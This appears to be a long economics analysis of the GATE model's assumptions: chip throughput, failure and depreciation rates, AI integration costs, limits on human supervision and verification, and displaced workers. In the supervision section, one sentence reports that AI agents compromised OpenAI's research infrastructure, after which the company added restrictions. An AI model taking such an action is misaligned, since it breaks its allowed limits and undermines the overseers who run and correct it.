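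The number of digital workers can grow faster than computing power. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure is based on an index that also covers memory and communication between chips (Epoch AI, *AI chips*).

New chips need to run only 2.25 times as many agents per unit of arithmetic as old ones to produce the gap between the two growth rates. Suppose last year's chips supply 100 units of arithmetic and run 100 agents. Companies then add chips that supply another 160 units, so computing capacity grows 2.6-fold. If the new chips run 2.25 agents per unit, they add 360 agents, and capacity for agents grows 4.6-fold.

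Tests of actual chips show gains of this kind. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, Nvidia's newer chip produces 12 to 19 times as many tokens per second as the older one, depending on how fast each user's answer has to arrive. The GB300 and the GB200 are more closely related, so comparing them is cleaner. The GB300 does arithmetic 1.5 times as fast and reads memory no faster, but SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports up to 2.83 times as many tokens from a very large model. The GB300 has more memory, so a rack of them can divide the model and its users among the chips in a more efficient arrangement that doesn't fit on the older rack.

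To include such gains in GATE, a modeller could give runtime compute its own hardware efficiency and let that efficiency grow faster for a few years. The difference probably can't last, because arithmetic speed will limit the gains once memory stops being the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total memory speed is growing 4- to 4.5-fold a year, which is faster than the growth in its total arithmetic speed.

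### How many tokens the chips can produce

The earlier estimate of how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI published in May 2026, covers 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s. Together, these chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed they were installed in racks of 72.

Answering a request takes two stages. The chips first process the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. They then generate the answer one token at a time, and memory speed usually limits this step. Epoch AI estimates how long the arithmetic and the data movement each take. It assumes that a well-run system does both at once, by processing new prompts while it generates answers to earlier ones, so the slower of the two determines the overall speed.

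For example, suppose a rack of GB200s serves B users at the same time, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds, and moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. Most of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the weights, which all users share, so adding users raises the rack's output until there are about 870 of them. Beyond that point arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding users slows every answer without raising total output.

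Epoch AI also assumes that a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once. In theory, a GB200 rack can then produce a little over 600,000 tokens a second, and all the racks together can produce 36 billion. To correct for delays and inefficient software, Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 speed tests of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same basic design. The chips in these tests reached about 65% of their top arithmetic speed and 30% of their top memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. After this correction, the total for short prompts is 20 billion tokens a second.

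The last column of the table divides the output by 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI considers roughly the lowest speed users find acceptable.

| Input tokens per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous streams |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

A token stream running day and night produces 3 million tokens a day. The earlier estimates of a day's work range from 240,000 to 8 million tokens, so one stream could do the work of 0.4 to 13 workers, or less if attempts fail or the agent has to wait for a program or a person. The model must also be able to do the work. Epoch AI rates Kimi K2.6 about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025.

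The largest number of streams is possible only with short prompts. Coding agents typically receive about 25,000 input tokens per request, and sometimes several hundred thousand. With the longest prompts in the table, and if a day of programming takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, the Blackwell chips could do the work of 5 to 54 million programmers, provided the model succeeded at it. This estimate excludes the world's other chips, but it also assumes that no Blackwell chips are used for training.

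### Demand for tokens

Epoch AI compares this capacity with several rough measures of demand. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research group Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year, but Epoch AI expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow only 3.4-fold a year.

The 5 billion tokens probably include input. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, providers were generating about 560 million output tokens a second, and the Blackwell chips could generate 36 times as many. If demand kept growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, that margin would last a little over three years. It could disappear much sooner, because some of the chips are needed for training, prompts are getting longer and many customers want models larger than Kimi K2.6.

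Programmers alone could use up the capacity for long prompts. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day on Epoch AI's assumptions. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every programmer who uses AI daily, perhaps 14 million people, used tokens at the Meta rate, they would need about 200 million tokens a second. At the Apple rate, they would need about 4 billion. The Blackwell chips can supply only 500 million tokens a second with the longest prompts.

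These measures mix large and small models, and part of the growth in demand comes from models getting cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running efficiency triples each year. Combined with 3.4-fold yearly growth in capacity, that would let the world do about ten times as much work of a given quality each year as the year before, which matches the growth in demand. A shortage is therefore more likely for the largest models than for work that smaller ones can learn to do. Epoch AI expects large models' tokens to become more expensive and customers to keep them for their most valuable work, while everyday users move to smaller models. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

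## Depreciation and obsolescence of chips and models

In *GATE*, the economy loses 30% of its computing capacity every year and has to buy new chips to replace it. This figure needs careful interpretation because chips and models can lose value without any loss of computing power.

When a chip breaks, the FLOP it supplied are lost. A working chip may lose most of its resale value because newer ones do more for the same money, but it still performs as many operations per second as it did when new. That capacity is lost only if the owner switches the chip off to free its power and space. When a better model appears, the old one loses its users, but the chips that ran it can run the new one.

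Suppose a company has 1,000 chips. In one year 40 of them break, the resale price of the others falls by 30%, and a new model does each job with half the compute of the old one. The company has lost 4% of its FLOP and about a third of the value of its chips, but the remaining 960 chips can do 92% more work than all 1,000 could before.

### Where GATE's 30% comes from

The main text of *GATE* attributes the 30% to both hardware failures and obsolescence. The appendix derives it from failures alone, using records from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan had 18,688 GPUs (graphics processing units), the kind of chip that now does most AI work. The appendix says they lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and takes one divided by this time as the yearly failure rate. The result is about 36%, which the appendix gives as roughly 30%.

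The records show far fewer failures. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), the study GATE cites, covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. At 30% a year, about 30,000 GPUs would have failed. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016, of which 4,220 failed before observation ended. Only a few of the GPUs installed later failed, so the failure rate over the 100,000 GPU-years was roughly 4% a year.

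The most likely explanation is that the 2.8-year figure leaves out the time that surviving GPUs would have kept working. Suppose 20 out of 100 GPUs fail after an average of three years, and the other 80 are still running when the machine shuts down after six years. The 100 GPUs have run for a total of 540 years with 20 failures, which is a failure rate of 3.7% a year. Dividing one by the three-year average, which covers only the GPUs that failed, gives 33% a year.

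Titan's GPUs also had a defect. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) reports that the machine at first had about one GPU failure a week, or 0.3% of its GPUs a year. Failures began to increase in mid-2015 because of a manufacturing fault on the card that held the chip. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the research, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, identifies the fault as corrosion of a resistor. At the peak, Titan lost 12 GPUs a day, a rate of 23% a year, which is still below GATE's rate.

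By July 2017, Titan's operators had replaced about 9,500 GPUs, many before they failed. Even if every replacement counts as a failure, Titan lost an average of only about 10% of its GPUs a year over its life. Zimmer and colleagues put the failure rate after the replacements at one a day among the new GPUs (about 4% a year) and five a day among the 9,188 old ones (about 20% a year).

### Failures in newer clusters

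Newer GPUs could be less reliable than Titan's. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory. But most data from recent clusters count interruptions to training runs, and a chip that interrupts a run may be working again within the hour.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports failures on a cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips and compares them with those during Meta's training of Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) covers a larger training job. The last row of the table comes from *DumpsterCluster* (2026). Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster from second-hand V100s, which Nvidia released in 2017, and ran language models on it for a year.

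| Cluster | Recorded events | Events per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 17 |
| 504 B200s | 17 failures in 55 days | 22 |
| About 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | about 10, with eight GPUs per server |
| 128 second-hand V100s | 1 failed GPU in a year | 0.8 |

The first three rates look close to GATE's, but they include software faults and errors that a restart can clear. In the run on 32,000 GPUs, hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, yet the job spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training. *Leto* separates failures that require a reset, repair or replacement from those after which training can resume on the same chips, and finds many of the latter in production reports.

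Even after a serious error, hardware is often back in service within hours. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. In one incident, a fault in a control processor disabled a server for 23 hours, until its operators rebooted it. On average, the servers were available 99.5% of the time.

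The strongest evidence for a high rate comes from IBM. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), the company reported hardware failures of 2 to 5% a month, many of which its suppliers had to repair. These failures add up to 24 to 60% a year, but the stock of chips doesn't shrink by that much each year because repaired chips return to it. If each repair takes a month, 2 to 5% of the chips are missing at any time, and the number of digital workers is lower by the same percentage.

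A modeller should also subtract spare chips from usable capacity only once, because a depreciation rate would subtract them again each year. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs need 5 to 20% more GPUs than they use, to cover for those out of service, and Cao and colleagues kept 10% in reserve.

The V100 figure is the only one in the table that counts failed GPUs, but the sample is small, and Cao and colleagues stress-tested the chips and discarded the weak ones beforehand. One failure among 128 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Nobody seems to have published the share of current chips that fail permanently. Titan's 4% is a reasonable guess, and 10% would be a cautious one.

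### What a chip costs per year

The owner of a chip has money tied up in it, may lose it to a failure, and will get less for it when selling. Economists combine these costs in a formula for *user cost*, which Dale Jorgenson introduced in the 1960s:

user cost per year = P × (r + δ + π).

The user cost of a chip is P(r + δ + π) a year, where P is the price of the chip, r the interest rate, δ the share of capacity that fails each year, and π the rate at which the price of an equally good chip falls. The price in GATE's appendix is $40,000 a chip. If r is 10% and δ is 30%, the user cost is $16,000 a year when the price of an equally good chip is constant, and $28,000 when it falls by 30% a year.

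The table adds two cases with a failure rate of 4%. The last column uses the earlier token-based estimate that a digital worker needs a fifth of an H100.

| Failures per year | Fall in price per year | User cost per year | Per hour | Per digital worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | $16,000 | $1.83 | $3,200 |
| 30% | 30% | $28,000 | $3.20 | $5,600 |
| 4% | 30% | $17,600 | $2.01 | $3,520 |
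| 4% | none | $5,600 | $0.64 | $1,120 |

The figure of $28,000 is right only if 30% of chips break and the survivors also lose 30% of their value. If the first 30% already includes obsolescence, the formula counts obsolescence twice. With 4% for failures and 30% for falling prices, the cost is close to the rent of $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, although rent also covers electricity and buildings.

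### Chips as vintages

Early growth models assumed that technical progress makes all machines more productive, whatever their age. Robert Solow dropped this assumption in *Investment and Technical Progress* (1960). In his model, a machine embodies the technology of the year it was built, and later inventions help only those who buy new machines. Economists call machines from the same year a vintage.

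Solow showed that, under certain conditions, machines of all ages can still be added up into a single stock:

J(t) = ∫ q(v) × I(v) × e^(−δ(t − v)) dv.

I(v) is the investment in year v, q(v) is the quality of the machines a dollar bought that year, and the last factor is the share that survives to year t. The stock J grows by q × I − δJ a year. GATE's equation for physical compute has the same form, with hardware efficiency in place of q. GATE uses the older assumption for software, since better algorithms improve every chip at once.

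Vintage models became a standard way to study equipment that improves quickly. In *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (1997), Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell attributed about 60% of postwar American productivity growth to improvements in new equipment.

In Solow's formula, δ covers only physical losses. An old machine keeps the weight it had when it was new, and progress shows up in the greater weight of new machines. If the stock is instead measured in units of the newest machine, every improvement makes the old machines count for less, and the depreciation rate becomes δ plus the growth rate of q. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds an obsolescence rate to the failure rate in this way, but only when it compares the installed computers with the best available.

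Both methods give the same answer if the modeller uses one consistently. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, of which 4% fail in a year, and buys 500 new ones that are 40% faster.

- In units of the old chip, the company has 960 + 700 = 1,660.
- In units of the new chip, it has 686 + 500 = 1,186, which is again 1,660 old chips.
- If the modeller writes the old chips down to 686 but counts the new ones as 700, the total is 1,386, which is 17% too low.

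The last calculation counts obsolescence twice. *GATE* measures its stock in FLOP and already accounts for the higher efficiency of new chips, so its depreciation rate should include only chips that stop working. Hardware efficiency in the model initially grows by 27.5% a year. Adding 4% for failures gives 31.5%, close to the default depreciation rate of 30%. The default is therefore about right for the rate at which a chip loses value, but several times too high for the rate at which the economy loses FLOP.

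GATE may also overestimate how useful old chips remain, because it assumes that new software helps them as much as it helps new chips. The V100s that Cao and colleagues bought have only 16 gigabytes of memory each, so running a model with 70 billion parameters meant splitting it among up to 80 of them. With electricity of average carbon intensity, the V100s caused about four times the emissions per token of current hardware on a model with 8 billion parameters, and more than 40 times on the larger model. A modeller could allow for this by applying less of each software improvement to older chips.

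### When owners switch off working chips

In Solow's model, no machine ever becomes worthless, because firms can run an old machine with fewer workers. Leif Johansen had proposed a different model in 1959, in which each machine needs a fixed number of workers once it has been built. As wages rise, staffing the oldest machines eventually costs more than the revenue from their output, and firms scrap them even though they still work.

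For chips, electricity takes the place of labour. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly one kilowatt including cooling and its share of the server's power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 8 cents an hour, so the rent would have to fall 96%, from $2 an hour to 8 cents, before electricity alone made the chip unprofitable to run.

Owners retire chips much sooner if they can't get more power. Goedecke, a software engineer, discusses this case on his blog, using rough figures in which Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. A site with only enough power for 1,000 A100s could replace them with 500 B100s, which do the work of 2,500 A100s. With enough power for both sets of chips, the site could do the work of 3,500 A100s.

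This loss is real, but a constant depreciation rate describes it badly because old chips are removed only when better ones are ready to replace them. A limit on electricity would describe it more accurately. The removed chips may also stay in the world's stock. The V100s in Cao and colleagues' cluster had already been used in commercial data centres. The price of that model fell 99.4%, from $10,000 new to $60 in March 2026, with no loss of FLOP.

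### How long companies expect servers to last

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. According to their annual reports, Microsoft lengthened that period from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Meta moved to five and a half years in January 2025 and expected the change to reduce its depreciation expense for the year by $2.9 billion. That same month, Amazon shortened the period for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of development in AI.

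These changes affect reported profits but not the chips. A $60,000 server adds $10,000 a year to expenses if it is depreciated over six years, and $20,000 a year if it is depreciated over three. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that the large cloud companies were making their profits look better by depreciating their equipment over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, because Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years.

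Nvidia replied that its customers' assumption of a four-to-six-year useful life matches how long they use its chips, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used. CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, said that when a contract for a group of H100s ended, it rented them to a new customer at 95% of the original price. Both companies have an interest in chips having long lives, and CoreWeave's example may not be typical.

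An old chip can keep earning the same rent when new chips are scarce. Nobody will pay the old rent if anyone can buy a new chip that does twice the work for the same money. But when new chips have been sold out for months, customers who need compute now will bid for whatever is running. If the chip in the earlier example keeps its price for a year, its user cost is only $5,600. The owner may face a much larger fall in price once supply catches up.

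Resale prices depend less on companies' own statements. Cao and colleagues fitted curves to eBay prices, and these curves can be compared with straight-line depreciation of a chip over six years.

| Age | V100, share of original price | A100, share of original price | Six equal yearly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 37% | 73% | 33% |
| 5 years | 18% | 42% | 17% |

On these figures, six years was not too long for either chip. The V100 was about a year older than the table shows, because Cao and colleagues count its age from May 2018 instead of its release in 2017. However, the curves are based on few prices and can be far off. For May 2024, the curve gives a price of about $710 for a V100, while Cao and colleagues paid $215 each for a large batch. Demand for AI chips also soared midway through the A100's life, and today's chips may not benefit from a similar rise.

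Operators keep their chips for widely different lengths of time. Cao and colleagues say that commercial data centres usually keep them for about three years, which matches the warranty. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, use GPUs intensively for five to six years and then for several more years on lighter work. Since chips can last five to six years under heavy use, commercial owners probably replace them after three more by choice than because of physical wear.

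*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that a new data centre typically earns back its initial cost within a few quarters, so its owners can afford to replace the equipment often. If that holds, the investment can be profitable even if the equipment is short-lived, but the owners will have to keep buying chips to maintain the same capacity.

### When a model becomes obsolete

A trained model doesn't wear out, so *GATE* doesn't depreciate training compute, and its AI therefore never loses the ability to do a task. But a model can lose its commercial value within months, when its developer or a rival releases a better one.

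A model's short commercial life raises the average cost of each hour of work, because the developer has less time to recover the cost of training. The hypothetical model introduced earlier cost $1 billion to train and costs $2 an hour to run. If customers use it for a billion hours a year, each hour costs an average of $2.50 over two years of use, $3 over one year and $4 over six months.

The number of digital workers usually rises when a model becomes obsolete. Eight months after o4-mini was released, GPT-5.2 matched its score on hard mathematics problems for about a third of the cost. If the whole saving came from using less compute, a company that switched could do about three times as much of this work on the same chips. GATE already includes such gains in its software efficiency. Subtracting the old model's lost value from the stock of compute would count an improvement as a loss.

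### How much replacement slows growth

Scrapping chips at a fixed age removes a much smaller share of a fast-growing stock than of a constant one. If every owner scrapped chips after three years, a stock of constant size would lose a third each year. But the computing power that companies add has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so three-year-old chips make up only a small part of the total. At that growth rate, a three-year life removes about 6% of the world's computing power a year, and a six-year life removes 0.4%. The dispute over accounting lives therefore has very little effect, for now, on the number of digital workers, though it matters a great deal to shareholders.

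The depreciation rate has a larger effect in GATE, because expanding quickly is so expensive there. With the default values, capacity initially grows 2.7-fold a year. Lowering depreciation from 30% to 4% would raise this to about 3.5-fold. It would also cut the annual cost of maintaining a constant stock, including GATE's adjustment costs, from 69% of the stock's list price to less than 5%.

In the real economy, the effect depends on how much companies buy:

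| New capacity in a year, as a share of the stock | Net growth with 4% depreciation | Net growth with 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 200% | 196% | 170% |
| 50% | 46% | 20% |
| 20% | 16% | −10% |

The choice of depreciation rate hardly matters in the first row, which is close to the tripling of the world's AI computing power in 2025, but it matters a great deal once purchases level off. If companies add 100 units of capacity every year, the stock eventually stops growing at about 330 units with 30% depreciation and at 2,500 units with 4%.

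Owners could again retire chips at a high rate at that point, because old chips would make up more of the stock and owners short of power would want to replace them. But if hardware progress has also slowed, new chips would be little better than old ones, and owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running until they fail.

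## Integration, supervision and reallocation

A working chip adds to the labour supply only if someone can put its digital workers to use. In *GATE* this is immediate and free, because every digital worker on an automated task counts as much as a person. Real firms have to fit AI systems into their work and then check the results. People whose tasks the systems take over have to find other work. Buying more chips doesn't directly reduce the cost of any of this.

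### Fitting AI into a firm

Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle claims. It has to connect the system to its customer records, decide which claims still go to staff, rewrite its procedures, and work out who pays when the system wrongly rejects a claim. Most of this is a one-time cost, and it is about the same whether the insurer later runs ten digital workers or ten thousand.

One-off costs favour large firms and common tasks. If the changes cost $1 million and AI then saves $5 per claim, an insurer with a million claims a year recovers the money in about ten weeks, while one with 10,000 claims a year needs 20 years. Even if compute became free and the saving rose to $6, the small insurer would need almost 17 years, so it will probably wait until someone sells a ready-made system.

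Some of the costs recur, such as the compensation an insurer can expect to pay for mistakes, which grows with the number of claims. The law may also reserve certain work for people, such as judging court cases, and firms can't remove that restriction by spending more. Epoch AI lists such rules among the bottlenecks that *GATE* leaves out.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use the term "productivity J-curve" for the way a useful technology can at first seem to make firms less productive. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising its work around AI. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9 million. If it reaches $12 million the next year, measured productivity jumps by a third. Statisticians mostly don't count new procedures and skills as output, so they understate productivity in the first year.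 They then overstate its growth in the second because they leave out what the firm invested to get there. Weak early productivity figures are therefore compatible with large gains later, but they would look the same if AI turned out to be of little use.

Davidson's milestones allow for some delay, because he counts a task once organisations could rearrange their work around the AI within a year. One software company shows how long this can take even under good conditions. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers 12 months to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it takes effect.

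He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. To allow for other trends, they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the company announced the target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and roughly doubled after nine months of use.

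The effect of AI alone is less certain. After removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate a gain of 46% at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Two other methods give average effects of adoption of 14% and 18%, neither of which is significant at the 5% level. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

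The gain was 44% in codebases created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer codebases also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI is harder to fit into established systems.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on the company's main AI tool rose 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Some of the extra spending replaced spending on another tool, which the figures leave out. Even so, assuming that output grows in proportion to runtime compute would have greatly overestimated the rise in pull requests.

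### How many digital workers one person can supervise

If each digital worker needs s hours of human attention for every hour it works, and H people supervise full time, the number of digital workers N can't exceed

N = H/s.

If each digital worker needs three minutes of human time an hour (s = 0.05), one person can support at most 20 digital workers, however many chips are available. Suppose a company has 100 supervisors and 100 digital workers, and its computing capacity triples every year. It reaches the limit of 2,000 digital workers in less than three years. After that, the same 100 supervisors can support a digital workforce that keeps tripling only if s falls by two thirds every year.

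The practical limit is lower, because several digital workers may need help at the same time. In a standard model of one mechanic minding many machines, a person who supervises 20 digital workers, each needing three minutes of help an hour, keeps only about 17 of them working on average while the others wait for an answer. Supervisors can reduce the waiting by sharing their requests.

In the takeoff models, people would have almost no time to supervise each digital worker. If all 3.6 billion people in GATE's labour force supervised full time, each of the 3.7 trillion initial digital workers would get about 3.5 seconds of attention an hour. Davidson's 10 trillion copies of the first AGI, running day and night, would each get 0.3 seconds. That may be enough for simple work, since nobody checks every character a scanner reads. So little supervision is hard to imagine for research or management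 unless people trust the systems to work almost entirely alone.

Current practice is far from that. OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If the researchers had done nothing but supervise, s would have been 0.32, but they also did other work, so it was lower. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. We can't calculate s from this share, because an intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour's work, but success often depended on someone being available.

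Supervision also limits the savings from cheaper compute. Suppose a task takes $5 of compute and $10 of human review. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls only from $15 to $10.50, and review makes up 95% of it. Halving the review time instead would bring the total to $10, the same as making compute free.

### A theory of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the economy around the cost of checking AI's work. The cost of automating a task falls as compute and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying it is

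w × t/S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes for mistakes to come to light, and S is the expert's experience. Programmers learn of some errors within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to reveal itself. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because someone remains liable in the meantime. Experienced people can judge the work sooner, but they also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience earns three times the wage, verification costs 50% more.

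In this model, AI labour is useful only on tasks that people can afford to verify. If chips could supply a million digital workers but only 30% of tasks meet this condition, the economy gains 300,000 workers. This limit is looser than H/s because the equation doesn't require supervisor time for each additional worker. If the verifiable share stays constant, doubling AI labour still doubles the useful part.

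Catalini and colleagues also assume that unverified AI labour produces nothing of value and wastes resources. That seems too strong, because unchecked work is often correct. Suppose 90% of unchecked jobs are worth $20 each and the rest each cause $50 of damage. The average job is still worth $13. If each bad job instead causes $500 of damage, the average job loses $32. Whether a firm should skip the check therefore depends on both how common errors are and how much damage they cause.

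The supply of competent supervisors could also shrink. People usually learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it first, and Catalini and colleagues warn that automating junior jobs would remove this training. H would then fall just as firms needed more people to check AI's work.

### What happened to code review

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

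These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only a little more than the number of reviewers. Careful human review thus grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, as the supervision limit would suggest. The company got past the limit by giving each change less human attention.

That didn't visibly harm quality. The share of changes that were later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change than to add a feature. But these measures can miss faults that appear later and code that becomes harder to maintain. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer from first human review to approval.

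Human review of AI-written code is often limited elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular software projects. About 61% had no recorded review, though someone may have looked at them without commenting. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Whether each AI-written change needs more human effort is less clear. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds.

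Review is only one stage between writing code and delivering a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

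| Stage of production | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

With AI, lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose by only 30%, so counting digital workers by lines of code would overstate AI's effect on releases. Demirer and colleagues find that this pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. In the earlier example of design and assembly, that elasticity would lower the ceiling on output from 200 to 126. The estimate is for stages of software production, though, so it can't simply replace GATE's value for tasks across the whole economy.

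Releases are an imperfect measure, because one release can contain many improvements. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found that total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them, even though most had more new apps. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

### When AI does the integrating and checking

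The main counterargument is that AI will take over integration and supervision as well. To some extent it already has. According to OpenAI, researchers ask other teams for technical help less often now that agents can solve many of their problems, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. If agents could cut the small insurer's integration cost from $1 million to $50,000, the insurer would recover the money in one year instead of 20.

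Using AI to check work replaces spending on human labour with spending on compute, which can keep falling. In the table, AI uses as much compute to check a task as to do it, and people review only a tenth of the tasks.

| Who checks | Compute for the work | AI checking | Human review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | $5 | none | $10 | $15 |
| The same, with compute ten times cheaper | $0.50 | none | $10 | $10.50 |
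| AI checks everything, people check a tenth | $5 | $5 | $1 | $11 |
| The same, with compute ten times cheaper | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1 | $2 |

The checking halves the number of digital workers that a given stock of chips can run but raises the supervision limit tenfold, so it is worthwhile for a company with plenty of chips and few supervisors.

The saving depends on the checker catching mistakes that the first system made. Suppose AI gets 10% of jobs wrong and the checker misses a tenth of those errors, so 1% of jobs go out with a mistake. If the two systems share blind spots that hide half of all errors, and the checker still misses a tenth of the rest, the figure rises to 5.5%. If each mistake costs $200, the $2 task costs about $4 in the first case and $13 in the second, which is more than the $10.50 for full review by people who catch everything. Catalini and colleagues warn that using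 AI to verify AI creates false confidence. Human reviewers also miss errors, so the comparison depends on how well people and AI checkers do on the same work.

A checker also needs a standard to check against. AI can run a program's tests without help, but someone has to decide whether the tests cover what users want. Catalini and colleagues treat a check as ordinary work that AI can automate as soon as it becomes measurable, and reserve "verification" for checks that can't yet be measured. Verification therefore remains a human job in their model partly by definition, and the open question is how quickly the set of unmeasurable checks shrinks.

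Permission and liability are harder to automate than the technical work. An agent can write the software that connects it to an insurer's customer records, but the insurer still has to decide whether to grant access, and someone has to pay for serious mistakes. Another company could accept that risk for a fee, as Catalini and colleagues expect. Supervision would then have a price per task, which would fall only if the systems proved reliable.

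Firms may also tighten supervision after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. In August, further security rules for its Astra model cut the computing allocated to models of that class by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the reduction, so most of the chips stayed in use, but researchers had less freedom to choose which models to run.

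The economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI objects that the model holds the relationship between people and AI constant, even though systems that now assist experts may later supervise or replace them. A modeller could represent this change by giving each task its own value of s and letting it fall as AI becomes more reliable. The supervision limit would then delay the growth of the digital workforce for a time that depends on how quickly people come to trust AI. The limit would be permanent only for tasks where people insist on checking the work themselves.

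### Where displaced people go

When AI takes over a task, the people who used to do it can help relieve bottlenecks in other tasks. *GATE* models two extreme cases. In the default version, the planner can move everyone to other tasks immediately. In the other, each person can do only one task and contributes almost nothing once AI does it in unlimited amounts.

If AI does a share x of tasks in unlimited amounts and the stock of ordinary capital stays the same, output in GATE's default equations rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x) when no displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and by a factor of 1/(1 − x)^1.65 when they all do.

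| Share of tasks automated | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 9.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |

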